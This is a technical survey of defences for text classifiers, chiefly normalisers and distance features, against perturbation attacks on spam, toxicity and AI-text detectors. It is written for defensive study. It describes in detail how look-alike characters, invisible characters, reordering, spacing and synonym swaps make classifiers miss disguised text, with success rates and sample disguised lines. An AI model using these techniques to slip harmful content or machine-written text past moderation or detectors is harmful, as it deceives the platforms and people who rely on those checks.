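# Input normalisation and perturbation-magnitude features as defences for text classifiers

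## What the defence does and what it defends against

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a category, such as spam or legitimate mail, hate speech or ordinary comment, machine-written or human-written. People who want their text classified as harmless often alter it first by swapping letters for look-alikes, inserting invisible characters, misspelling words or rewording whole sentences. These changes, called perturbations, make the classifier mislabel text that a human reader can still understand.

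A defender can use a normaliser, a function N that maps each incoming text x to a canonical text N(x). All texts that the normaliser treats as the same map to one canonical text, so "paypal" in Latin letters and "pаypal" with a Cyrillic "а" both become the Latin word. The defender can then give the classifier N(x) in place of x, or measure the distance between x and N(x) and give the classifier that distance as evidence. Numbers that measure this distance are called perturbation-magnitude features.

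### From characters to a score

A computer stores text as a sequence of numeric codes. Unicode, the near-universal standard, gives each character its own code, such as U+0061 for the Latin "a" and U+0430 for the Cyrillic "а". Most fonts draw these two letters alike, but a classifier receives only the codes. Its tokeniser splits the sequence into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model looks up a list of learned values for each number and combines them into a score, which runs from 0 to 1 in the examples below. The system flags the text if the score passes a threshold.

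Many tokenisers build their vocabulary by merging character sequences that occur often in a large body of text, so a common brand name such as "paypal" fills one or two tokens, say "pay" and "pal". If an attacker replaces the first "a" with a Cyrillic "а", the word looks the same to a reader. But the tokeniser has hardly any vocabulary entries that mix two alphabets, so it splits the word into fragments, perhaps "p", "а", "yp" and "al" (the exact split varies between tokenisers). What the model learned about "pay" followed by "pal" then no longer applies. Older systems with a dictionary of whole words lose even more, because they map every unfamiliar word to the same "unknown" entry. Invisible characters do similar damage. According to *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021), they can break a word into shorter ones when placed inside it, and they add an unknown token when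 placed between words.

Swapping a few characters can make a detector much less reliable. In *SilverSpeak*, Creo and Pudasaini (2024) found that replacing 10% of the characters in a sample text changed the tokenisation 70% of the time. They also ran seven detectors of AI-written text on five datasets. Replacing 5% of the characters reduced the average correlation between verdict and truth from 0.64 to 0.17, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) attacked a detector built on the language model RoBERTa. With about 15 swapped letters per text, 13% of machine-written samples evaded detection, and the share levelled off at 41% at 60 letters.

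Several of these detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens t₁ … tₙ it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, since a language model picks likely words. Creo and Pudasaini attribute the evasion to two effects of look-alike characters, which split the text into more tokens and make each altered token less probable. But only the drop in probability can raise perplexity, because the formula averages over tokens. Two of the seven detectors, DetectGPT and Ghostbuster, drifted towards "human" at low replacement rates but labelled almost everything as AI-generated at high ones, so the attack does not always make text look human to a detector.

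### Three levels of perturbation

*Modeling the Attack* (Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues, 2025) sorts perturbations by whether the attacker changes characters, words or sentences. The table shows the line "Claim your free prize today" changed at each level.

| Level | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Look-alike letters | Clаim your frее prize today (one Cyrillic "а", two Cyrillic "е") |
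| Character | Invisible character | Claim your free prize today (with a zero-width space stored after "fr") |
| Character | Typos | Claim yuor fre prize today |
| Character | Spacing | Claim your f r e e prize today |
| Word | Synonyms | Collect your complimentary award today |
| Sentence | Paraphrase | There is a gift with your name on it, at no cost, if you pick it up before midnight |

Character-level changes are the easiest to make. Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) note in *Adversarial Text Normalization* that people on social networks add punctuation, change fonts and insert zero-width characters with little or no knowledge of machine learning, and that such tricks make up a large proportion of the practical threats to deployed language models. The four classes of change that Boucher and colleagues list as leaving no visible trace are invisible characters, look-alikes, reorderings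 and deletions. A reordering uses control characters meant for right-to-left scripts to make the displayed order of the letters differ from the stored order. A deletion adds a letter followed by a backspace character, so that the letter is stored but not displayed. Deletions are harder to use in practice because most systems drop the deleted characters when someone copies and pastes the text.

Changes to words and sentences are visible, but a reader who has never seen the original has nothing to compare them with. Such changes can also stay close to the original meaning. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested a synonym attack that replaced a median of 21% of the words in a document. The altered text had a sentence similarity of 0.92 to its source, compared with 0.87 for an automatic paraphrase. Teja and colleagues also list antonym replacement and random word deletion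 at the word level. These fit the definition of a perturbation poorly because they can change the meaning, for example by replacing "accept" with "refuse".

The level of a perturbation matters for the defence because a normaliser has to reverse the change. A table can map the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a" every time, but no table can show whether "complimentary" replaced "free" in the original text.

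### Two uses of a canonical form

Suppose a phishing mail contains the line "Your pаypаl account is locked", with two Cyrillic "а"s and a zero-width space inside "locked". A classifier with a threshold of 0.5 scores the plain version at 0.95 and the disguised version at 0.40, so it misses the disguised one.

The normaliser deletes the zero-width space and looks up the remaining characters in a confusables table, which maps look-alike characters to the characters they imitate. The output is the plain line. Unicode's own normalisation forms would not help here because they don't convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones.

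If the defender replaces x with its canonical form, the classifier computes f(N(x)) instead of f(x), so the score returns to 0.95 and the system flags the mail. Bitton and colleagues' Adversarial Text Normalizer works this way. It runs before the tokeniser and leaves the model unchanged, so a developer can respond to a new trick by adding a function instead of collecting new data and retraining. Their examples also show the limits of string rules, since the normaliser repairs fancy fonts and zero-width characters but leaves "@ugmented tex7" and "texht" unchanged.

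If the defender measures the distance, the classifier computes f(x, d(x, N(x))), where d stands for one or more measures of difference. One such measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. It is 3 for the phishing line (two substitutions and one deletion in a stored text of 30 characters) and 0 for the plain line. Teja and colleagues combine several measures, including the edit distance and the similarity in meaning between x and N(x), into a "discrepancy vector", which they feed to the classifier together with the tokens of the unnormalised text. The classifier learns during training which patterns of distance go with which label, with no indication of which texts an attacker has altered.

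Replacing a text with its normalised form removes both the disguise and the evidence of it. Measuring the distance between the two forms keeps that evidence, but the evidence is indirect. A distance of 3 shows that something altered the text or that its writer used characters outside the canonical set, but not that the text is spam. If the normaliser straightens curly quotation marks, a legitimate letter from a word processor also has a distance above zero. The usefulness of the distance therefore depends on how much more often spammers' texts differ from their canonical forms than other people's do. Shill and Nandi also distinguish between the two designs. They test normalisation alone, as a cleaning step before unchanged detectors, and describe the system of Teja and colleagues as using normalisation as a source of features.

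### Origins and settings

Security engineers put inputs into canonical form long before anyone trained a neural network on text. For example, a web server converts a requested file's path to one absolute form before checking whether the file is in a permitted folder. Many spellings of a path can lead to the same file, and a check on the spelling alone would miss some of them. Bitton and colleagues compare their normaliser to this kind of input sanitisation.

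Spammers and phishers had used odd encodings for years. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes how, in late 2018, the security team Avanan found phishing messages with zero-width characters in the middle of malicious web addresses. The messages got past Microsoft Office 365's protections.

In 2021, Boucher and colleagues showed systematically how little an attacker needs. Their attacker can query a model and see its output but not its internals. A search procedure tried different characters and positions, kept the most harmful candidates and varied them for up to ten rounds. The team tested it on systems for translation, toxic-content detection and three other tasks, including commercial products. One imperceptible change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three could break most of them. In a test on 250 toxic sentences, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions degraded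 IBM's toxicity classifier by up to 75%, taking an average of 18 seconds of computing per sentence. Invisible characters had no effect on that classifier, probably because its tokeniser discards them.

The paper also reports a defence that in effect normalises the text by rendering it as an image and running character recognition on it. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most that used look-alike characters, but it lowered translation quality on unaltered text by 6.2%. Boucher (2024), in *Deception and defense from machine learning to supply chains*, later applied the same kinds of attack to search engines and program source code.

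Content moderation is now a regular setting for the defence. Bitton and colleagues found that zero-width characters pushed the accuracy of hate-speech models below 15%, even though the models' developers had trained them on deliberately difficult examples. *Baszta* (2026) describes a safety classifier for Polish with a canonicaliser in front of the model. Six kinds of disguise changed 8.7% of the classifier's predictions without the canonicaliser and 3.0% with it. These figures probably overstate the canonicaliser's benefit, since it reverses transformations that its own developers applied.

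The third setting is the detection of AI-written text, the focus of most of the recent experiments. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), for example, cleans look-alike characters, invisible characters and spacing before tokenisation. Schools and employers use AI-text detectors to judge people, so error rates matter more here than in spam filtering.

### Counting the errors

In a simple example, a classifier scores ten messages, five innocent and five spam. The spammer then rewords the five spam messages and sends them again.

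| Messages | Scores |
|---|---|
| Innocent | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.70 |
| Spam, as first written | 0.15, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Spam, reworded | 0.60, 0.62, 0.65, 0.80, 0.90 |

The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of innocent texts that the system flags. With the threshold at 0.5, one of the five innocent messages scores above it, so the FPR is 20%. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of target texts that the system catches. Here it catches four of the five original spam messages, so the TPR is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 60%.

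Each threshold gives a different FPR and TPR, so researchers often fix the FPR and report the resulting TPR. TPR at 1% FPR is the share of target texts caught when the threshold flags 1% of innocent texts. Teja and colleagues justify this strict setting with the example of a detector wrongly accusing a student of plagiarism. Five innocent messages are too few to measure a 1% FPR, because each one flagged adds 20 percentage points. Shill and Nandi set their threshold on half of their unaltered human documents and measure on the other half. In their sample from RAID, a public benchmark for detectors, each half holds 720 documents, so a 1% FPR means that about seven of them score above the threshold.

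AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen target text scores higher than a randomly chosen innocent one, so guessing would give 0.5. The five original spam messages and five innocent ones form 25 pairs. The spam message scores higher in 21 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

Rewording the spam raises the AUROC to 22 out of 25, or 0.88, but the system now catches only two spam messages at the strict threshold of 0.75, down from three. The ranking improves because the weakest scores rose, but one of the strong scores fell below the threshold. Shill and Nandi found this pattern in Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models. Paraphrasing the machine-written texts raised its AUROC from 0.854 to 0.935 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 0.74 to 0.68.

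A detector's headline figures can also mean little if its threshold is badly placed. The detector that Creanga and Dinu tested caught 98.5% of machine-written texts at its default threshold of 0.5, but it also flagged 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts. At a threshold of 0.9999, the false positives disappeared, but the detector caught only 1.2% of the machine-written texts. These results are hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 1.000 that the same paper reports for scientific abstracts, because a perfect ranking implies that some threshold separates the two groups.

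## Rules that map characters to a canonical form

The simplest normalisers are short lists of string rules, each of which reverses one kind of alteration before the text reaches the tokeniser. The table below shows how a typical pipeline changes a line of spam. In the stored line, "Claim" has a Cyrillic "а" and two spaces after it (written ␣␣), "your" contains a zero-width space (written ⟨ZW⟩), "free" uses full-width letters from East Asian fonts, and full stops split "prize".

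| Step | Line after the step |
|---|---|
| Stored text | Clаim␣␣yo⟨ZW⟩ur ｆｒｅｅ p.r.i.z.e |
| Remove invisible characters | Clаim␣␣your ｆｒｅｅ p.r.i.z.e |
| Apply the Unicode form NFKC | Clаim␣␣your free p.r.i.z.e |
| Look up confusables | Claim␣␣your free p.r.i.z.e (now with a Latin "a") |
| Repair inserted punctuation | Claim␣␣your free prize |
| Collapse whitespace | Claim your free prize |

### The four Unicode forms

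Unicode can represent many characters in more than one way. For example, "é" can be stored as a single character or as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. The two versions look the same, but a simple search for one misses the other. The Unicode standard therefore defines four normalisation forms, each of which converts such variants to a single version.

*Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025) explains the two kinds of equivalence that Unicode's normalisation forms rely on. Canonically equivalent characters should always look and behave the same, like "é" stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalents share an abstract meaning but can differ in appearance or behaviour, like the joined "ﬁ" and the separate letters "fi". A form with a K in its name also replaces compatibility characters. The last letter of the name shows whether the form keeps accents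 separate from their letters (D, for decomposed) or joins them (C, for composed). The word "ﬁancé", stored with a joined "ﬁ" and a single "é", comes out differently in each of the four forms.

| Form | Replaces compatibility characters | Accents | Stored characters of "ﬁancé" |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFD | No | Separate | ﬁ, a, n, c, e, accent |
| NFC | No | Joined | ﬁ, a, n, c, é |
| NFKD | Yes | Separate | f, i, a, n, c, e, accent |
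| NFKC | Yes | Joined | f, i, a, n, c, é |

NFKC is useful against fancy fonts. Most decorative letters that people paste into social media posts are mathematical symbols, such as the double-struck "𝔸", and NFKC turns them into ordinary letters.

NFKC leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because neither canonical nor compatibility equivalence depends on appearance. Unicode treats this "а" as a separate letter from the Latin "a" and defines no simpler form for it. Merging letters by appearance would also damage ordinary text. For example, the Cyrillic capital "В" looks like a Latin "B", but its lowercase form is "в". If NFKC replaced the capital with a Latin "B", converting a Russian word to lowercase afterwards would put a Latin "b" in the middle of it.

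Creanga and Dinu tested NFKC against their look-alike attack. With 20% of characters replaced, 41% of machine-written texts evaded the RoBERTa detector, both with and without NFKC. Replacing common look-alikes with Latin letters from a lookup table reduced this to 2%. They tested one detector on English text and chose both the substitutions and the table, so the 2% is what a defender can expect from a table that fits the attack well.

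### Look-alikes, invisible characters and spaces

Unicode publishes a confusables table in the security standard UTS #39. Shill and Nandi count 1,861 entries that map to a character in ASCII, the basic set of unaccented letters, digits and punctuation. They also wrote their own table of 47 entries, covering 26 Cyrillic letters, 19 Greek letters and two others.

A table can also cover look-alikes made of several characters. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (Bhalerao, Al-Rubaie and colleagues, 2022) studied disguised Facebook posts, where people wrote `/\` for "A", as in `PLE/\SE`. It added 38 such combinations to Unicode's list. These entries are riskier than single letters because the same combinations occur in ordinary text. One maps `()` to "o", which would turn `print()` in a programming post into "printo".

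Invisible characters need a separate rule, because NFKC keeps zero-width spaces. Most of them belong to the Unicode category "format", which also contains soft hyphens and the marks that set the direction of writing. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara* deletes the whole category, including characters that have a legitimate use. Di Cristofaro shows that the emoji for a face with spiral eyes consists of a face with crossed-out eyes and a "dizzy" symbol, with a zero-width joiner between them, so a reader sees two emojis if the joiner is deleted.

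Deleting format characters also does not undo the reordering attack that Boucher and colleagues described, because removing the direction marks leaves the letters in their scrambled stored order. The normaliser would have to work out the displayed order before deleting the marks, then store the letters in that order. The deletion attack needs a separate rule, because the backspace is not a format character and the rule must also remove the letter before it.

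Whitespace collapse replaces every run of spaces with one space. If the rule counts line breaks as whitespace, it also removes the paragraphs.

### Inserted punctuation and censored words

Some punctuation belongs inside words, as in "don't", "well-known" and web addresses, so a normaliser can't delete all of it. Bitton and colleagues split the text at spaces and count the punctuation marks inside each word, ignoring those at either end. If the count is below a threshold or the word resembles a web address, their rule leaves the word unchanged. Otherwise it replaces the marks with spaces and joins neighbouring single letters, so "f.r.e.e" becomes "f r e e" and then "free".

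Bhalerao and colleagues instead look for a regular pattern. Their rule applies when about half of a word's characters are neither letters nor digits and, typically, the same character fills every second position, as in "t-e-x-t". It skips words of fewer than three characters because the inserted character must appear at least twice. Another step joins single letters separated by spaces, so "l i k e" becomes "like". A regular pattern seldom occurs by accident, so the rule should rarely damage ordinary writing. But it misses punctuation at irregular positions, as in "Pleas.e lik,e", which they leave to a different method.

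Bitton and colleagues collected toxic terms that users often censor. They gave each term a search pattern that fixes the first and last letters and allows punctuation in place of any letter between them, so `k!!l` becomes "kill". They also give `k***` as an example of censorship, but the pattern they describe would miss it because the last letter is replaced too. The rule would also change `k**l` to "kill" even if the writer meant "keel".

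Bhalerao and colleagues measured how much such rules help a classifier that recognises engagement bait, meaning posts that beg for likes or comments. They disguised every test word of three or more letters with one of ten perturbations. Their rules for inserted characters and look-alikes target five of the ten. One version of the classifier used FastText, which builds a word's vector from short sequences of letters. Its AUROC fell from 0.790 on the original posts to 0.635 on the disguised ones, and the rules raised it to 0.751. Adding disguised posts to the training data without the rules gave only 0.649. For a classifier built on the language model BERT, AUROC fell from 0.713 to 0.612, and the rules raised it to 0.649, recovering about a third of the loss.

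### Why the order matters

A rule can only match what the earlier rules have left in the text. If an attacker writes "A" as `/\` and hides a zero-width space between the two strokes, a table entry for `/\` will not match unless an earlier step has removed the invisible character.

Collapsing repeated spaces before joining spaced-out letters can erase word boundaries. In "w i n␣␣c a s h", only the double space marks where the first word ends. A normaliser that joins the letters first can use that gap to produce "win cash", but one that collapses the spaces first produces "wincash".

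The order of accent stripping and the confusables lookup can affect the result. A small confusables table may have an entry for the Cyrillic "е" but none for "ё". If the lookup runs first, it skips "ё", and accent stripping then leaves a Cyrillic "е" in the text. Stripping accents first avoids this, because the lookup then finds the plain "е" and replaces it with the Latin letter.

Unicode's full table and NFKC also map some characters differently. The table maps the bold mathematical "𝐈" to a lowercase "l", while NFKC maps it to a capital "I", so the result depends on which runs first. Shill and Nandi run the table before NFKC and observed capital "I" look-alikes becoming lowercase "l".

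Both examples are reasons to apply the Unicode form before the table. The pipeline in *DeBERTa-ConPara*, however, applies the table first, then converts curly quotation marks, dashes and fractions to ASCII, strips accents, deletes format characters and collapses whitespace. The order probably matters little in the benchmark tests described below, because their attack uses mostly plain Cyrillic and Greek letters. The paper also gives examples of the pipeline repairing "Th1s" and "tHiS", although none of the listed stages changes digits or case.

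### Meta's Adversarial Text Normalizer

The Adversarial Text Normalizer of Bitton and colleagues has three families of rules, which handle inserted characters, replaced characters and censored words. It processed about 77 texts a second on a server processor, or 6.7 million a day. It uses only string rules because methods that required knowledge of words would have taken too much computation.

The researchers disguised test texts with AugLy, a library that imitates common tricks on social media, and ran them through ten models. Five hate-speech models classified posts as hateful or not. Five inference models classified whether a piece of evidence supported a statement, contradicted it or did neither. The table gives the scores of one model for each task, in percent.

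| Disguise | Hate speech: disguised | Hate speech: normalised | Inference: disguised | Inference: normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 81.2 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| Zero-width characters | 49.0 | 81.1 | 36.2 | 65.3 |
| Fancy fonts | 51.1 | 80.0 | 39.1 | 64.0 |
| Unicode look-alikes | 58.1 | 80.0 | 44.9 | 63.6 |
| Inserted punctuation | 49.2 | 63.4 | 34.6 | 46.4 |
| Inserted spaces | 46.9 | 52.5 | 33.2 | 35.1 |
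| Digits and symbols for letters | 52.4 | 52.8 | 44.7 | 44.6 |
| Typos | 59.9 | 60.3 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| Split words | 58.4 | 58.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Merged words | 78.3 | 78.3 | 59.9 | 59.7 |

The normaliser recovers nearly all the lost performance when each altered character maps to one original. It recovers less when the attacker inserts punctuation, and very little when the attacker inserts spaces, because a space inside a word looks exactly like a space between words. Even after normalisation, both models remain close to guessing on texts with inserted spaces (one task has two possible answers and the other has three). Normalising these texts lowered the score of one of the other hate-speech models by 1.3 points.

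The largest gain came on HateCheck, a separate set of hate-speech tests. Zero-width characters had lowered one model's score to 0.6%, and the normaliser restored it to 49.5%, its score on the undisguised posts. Zero-width characters did not lower the BERT inference model's score, probably because its tokeniser drops them.

The last four rows show attacks that the normaliser does not cover. The paper is inconsistent about one of them, the use of digits and symbols in place of letters, as in "tex7". It lists these among the replacements the normaliser supports, but its examples and scores show no repair. The rules do little harm to text that they can't fix. A program generated all these attacks, and the average gain shrank to less than two points when security experts wrote them instead.

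### How much detection cleaning restores

Tests on AI-text detectors show in more detail what each rule contributes. Most use RAID, a benchmark from 2024. *DeBERTa-ConPara* describes it as containing more than 6.2 million machine-written texts from 11 language models, across eight kinds of writing that include news, recipes, poetry and Reddit posts. The human-written texts date from before 2022. RAID also includes versions of its texts altered by 11 attacks, such as look-alike characters, zero-width spaces, extra spaces, synonyms and paraphrase. Its maintainers withhold the labels for a tenth of the corpus, so developers must submit their detectors' scores to learn how well the detectors did on those texts.

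DetectRL, also from 2024, covers scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews, with machine-written versions from four language models. Shill and Nandi drew their sample from the benchmark's source files because they found a labelling error in its ready-made test sets. In one set, 336 of the 1,008 texts labelled as human contain machine-written text.

Both benchmarks use language models that are now several generations old. Their age affects how well a detector does on unaltered text more than it affects the cleaning results, because a rule that restores the original characters works whichever model wrote the text.

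Shill and Nandi took 720 machine-written and 1,440 human-written documents from each benchmark and applied every attack to both groups. They ran nine detectors without modifying them:

- Five compare the text's token probabilities in ways that need no training for the task. They are Binoculars, Lastde and three versions of Fast-DetectGPT, each with a different language model. Fast-DetectGPT estimates how much less probable a text becomes when some of its words change, and Lastde treats the sequence of token probabilities as a time series.
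- Two use older measures, the average log-probability of the tokens and their average rank among the language model's guesses.
- Two are classifiers that learned from labelled examples. The developers of RADAR trained it against a model that paraphrases texts to escape it. The other is a RoBERTa model that learned to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from people's.

Each detector's threshold was set for a 1% false positive rate on unaltered human text and stayed the same for all attacked and cleaned texts. The threshold is also fixed in deployment, because the operator doesn't know which texts are altered and so can't adjust it for them.

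Cleaning restored the text itself almost completely. Shill and Nandi measured how many three-character sequences a document shares with its original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Zero-width insertion reduced this overlap to 0.000, and cleaning raised it to 0.999, with 97% of the documents matching their originals exactly. The other 3% differed because NFKC had also changed characters in the original text. Cleaning returned documents with look-alikes to 0.988, but only 31% matched exactly. RAID's attack sometimes replaces a capital "I" with a Cyrillic letter that is missing from the 47-entry table.

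The next table shows how many machine-written RAID texts the detectors caught after cleaning, as a percentage of the number they caught when the texts were unaltered. Each cell gives the lowest and highest result among the nine detectors. All three settings remove zero-width characters and apply NFKC.

| Attack | 47-entry table | 47-entry table and whitespace collapse | Unicode's full table |
|---|---|---|---|
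| Zero-width characters | 100 | 99–100 | 100–102 |
| Look-alikes | 86–104 | 86–103 | 80–105 |
| Extra spaces | 0–92 | 90–100 | 92–101 |

Each attack needs its own rule. Without whitespace collapse, the RoBERTa classifier caught none of the texts with extra spaces, and with it the classifier returned to 90% of its normal rate. The full-table setting in the third column also handled extra spaces, which a table of characters can't merge, so it must have collapsed whitespace too. The middle column is therefore the fair comparison. Against look-alikes, the full table did slightly worse than the middle setting for some detectors and slightly better for others. It also increased the number of unaltered human texts wrongly flagged for four detectors, while the middle setting did so for one.

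A return to 100% only means that the detector works as well as it did before the attack. At 1% FPR, RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier each catch less than a quarter of machine-written texts, and Binoculars catches about three quarters. In one case, cleaning lowered the detection rate. Zero-width characters had made the log-probability detector flag 95% of machine-written texts and 98% of human ones. After cleaning, it caught 21% of machine-written texts, as before the attack, and its FPR fell back to 1%.

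The good results against look-alikes depend on whether the table covers the characters the attack uses. Shill and Nandi's small table covers those in RAID's attack and reversed 99.3% of the substitutions. On DetectRL, whose attack draws on other characters, it reversed only 61.8%, while Unicode's full table reversed 98.0%. Detection on DetectRL recovered to between 16% and 91% of its normal rate, and part of that shortfall arises because DetectRL's look-alike attack also replaces words. The DetectRL test is closer than the RAID test to the situation of a defender who doesn't know which characters an attacker will choose.

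None of the rules helped against synonyms. The overlap with the original was 0.689 before cleaning and 0.688 after it.

### Normalising the training data or the incoming text

Shill and Nandi normalised the input texts for existing detectors. A developer who trains a new detector can also normalise the training data, so that the model is trained and used on the same kind of text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* tests whether doing both helps.

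The team trained detectors based on the language model DeBERTa. The raw training set had 1.55 million texts, of which half were human-written and about a third came from RAID. Some models were trained on this raw text and others on a normalised version of it. The researchers tested every model on RAID's 672,000 hidden test texts, once with raw input and once with normalised input. A second set of models added handcrafted features, which lowered the overall detection rate for every combination of training and test input. The table shows the TPR at 1% FPR, in percent, for the models without these features.

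| Training text | Incoming text | No attack | Look-alikes | Zero-width spaces | All test texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 95.28 | 11.05 | 1.12 | 79.48 |
| Normalised | Normalised | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 94.52 |
| Raw | Raw | 97.17 | 85.78 | 73.80 | 93.78 |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.98 | 96.98 | 96.98 | 96.57 |

According to the paper's abstract, detection of the two attacks rises from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%. However, the low figures come from a model trained on normalised text, and the high one comes from a model trained on raw text. Normalising the input raises the raw-text model's detection from 85.78% to 96.98% on look-alikes and from 73.80% to 96.98% on zero-width spaces. It raises the normalised-text model's detection from the low figures above to 95.4%.

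After normalisation, the detection rate on attacked texts equals the rate on unattacked ones. This should happen if N reverses the attack completely, because the attacked text and its original then have the same canonical form and the classifier gives them the same score.

The same property explains the damage in training. RAID contains each human article in twelve versions, one unaltered and eleven attacked. If a training set contains a sentence in its original form, a copy with look-alikes and a copy with zero-width spaces, normalisation turns all three into the same string, and the usual deduplication then keeps only one. In a sample of 1,892 RAID texts, this left 1,223 distinct ones, a loss of 35.4%. The texts with look-alikes, zero-width characters or extra spaces all disappeared. A model trained on the rest, without examples of these attacks, has no defence if one reaches it without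 normalisation.

Raw training data therefore exposes the model to attacks, but only to those in the data. The training and test texts both come from RAID, so the 85.78% and 73.80% measure performance on attacks seen in training and give little evidence of performance on new ones. The normaliser has a similar limit, because it can only reverse substitutions that its rules cover.

In these tests, normalising the input lowered the raw-text model's detection of nine of the twelve kinds of test text by only 0.09 to 0.24 percentage points. On two other benchmarks without Unicode tricks, the results with and without it agreed to four decimal places. On Fast-DetectGPT, which has a different tokeniser and no trained classifier, normalisation raised the AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 on zero-width attacks and from 0.683 to 0.873 on look-alikes, and hardly changed the other results. Together with Shill and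 Nandi's results, this is strong evidence that a developer can add such rules to an existing detector without retraining it.

The evidence for training on raw data is weaker when the input is normalised. The best combination, raw training data with normalised input, scores 96.57%, which is 2.05 points above the 94.52% from normalising both. But when the researchers trained one configuration with three different random seeds, its TPR at 1% FPR varied by 10.68 points, and they trained each model in the main comparison only once. They argue that the comparison is fairer than this spread suggests because all the models used the same seed. This argument is convincing for the choice of input, where the same trained model processes both versions of a text, but less so for the choice of training data, because models trained on different texts can turn out differently even with the same seed. With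 raw input, training on raw data raised detection by 14.30 points, which is more than the spread between seeds.

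## Models that restore or rewrite the text

String rules such as those of Bitton and colleagues fail on typos, split words and digits in place of letters, because the right repair depends on the surrounding words. A model trained on text can use those words to turn the altered text into a likely original, which the defender gives to the classifier instead.

### Repairs that depend on context

The digit "1" stands for "l" in "1ove", for "i" in "th1s" and for itself in "1 May". A table that maps "1" to "l" repairs the first and gets the other two wrong. Typos are ambiguous too. Dropping one letter from "free", "fire" or "fare" can produce "fre", and in "Claim your fre prize today", only the surrounding words show that "free" was probably meant.

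*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that some look-alike characters in real phishing emails stand for different letters in different words. A lookup table gives only one letter for each character, so it gets some of these words wrong. It also misses any look-alike that nobody has added to it. *The Lies Characters Tell* (Cooper, Blanco and Surdeanu, 2025) found previously unseen look-alikes in a collection of offensive tweets in every year from 2009 to 2022.

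### Recognising misspelt words

One kind of learned normaliser predicts the intended word for each word in a sentence. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, built one to defend against an attacker who edits the letters inside a word by swapping two neighbours, dropping one, adding one or replacing one with an adjacent letter on the keyboard. The first and last letters stay in place, since people can still read words with a jumbled middle. When the team checked 50 reviews that had fooled a classifier this way, 48 still expressed their original sentiment.

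For each word, the recogniser receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, but not their order. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" therefore give the same input. A small neural network processes the sentence in both directions and outputs one of 10,000 known words at each position. It learns to recover the original words from film reviews that a program has misspelt. This training needs no sentiment labels, so a developer can train the recogniser on any suitable text and use it with several classifiers.

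Names and rare words often fall outside the recogniser's 10,000-word vocabulary. The researchers tried three ways of handling them: leaving the word as it is, replacing it with the neutral word "a", or using a second recogniser with a 78,000-word vocabulary. They then attacked a BERT classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative, trying every permitted edit until the label flipped. The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent.

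| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on attacked reviews | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Recogniser, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second vocabulary | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

In experiments by Pruthi and colleagues, one edit in a sentence halves the accuracy of the undefended classifier. Training on attacked reviews hardly helps, because what the classifier learns about one misspelling does not carry over to others. The best word recogniser recovers most of the lost accuracy but lowers accuracy on clean text by two points. It gets more words wrong than the version with a second vocabulary (10.6% against 6.9%), but it gives the attacker fewer outputs to choose from, which the paper measures as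 "sensitivity".

Replacing unknown words with "a" is a poor choice when names matter. On 200 sentence pairs that the classifier had to label as paraphrases or not, it lowered clean accuracy from 89.0% to 84.0% because it changed correctly spelt names. Leaving unknown words unchanged did not reduce clean accuracy on these pairs, and accuracy after one edit was 84.5%, compared with 60.0% without a defence.

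The training misspellings and the attacks use the same four edits, so these figures apply to a defender who has predicted the attack correctly. An attacker who changes first letters would produce misspellings of a kind the recogniser was not trained on.

### Training a rewriter to undo attacks

If an attacker replaces "free" with "complimentary", a spelling model has nothing to correct, because the new word is spelt correctly. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a rewriter called ATINTER to also undo such substitutions. ATINTER is a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a language model that turns one text into another.

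The training data came from TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms, one after another, until a classifier changes its label. The team ran it on film-review sentences from a dataset called SST-2 and kept every intermediate version. If the attack turns a sentence x into x̂₁, then x̂₂ and finally x̂ₖ, the rewriter T should satisfy

$$T(\hat{x}_i) = x \ \text{ for every } i \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } k, \qquad T(x) = x$$

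The first condition teaches the model to undo an attack at any stage. The second teaches it to leave unaltered text alone.

Placing ATINTER in front of a BERT classifier reduced its accuracy on clean SST-2 sentences only from 92.4% to 92.0%. It raised the share of TextFooler attacks that failed from 4.8% to 24.0% when the attacker could query the system without limit. This was the best result among the six defences compared, but about three in four attacks still succeeded.

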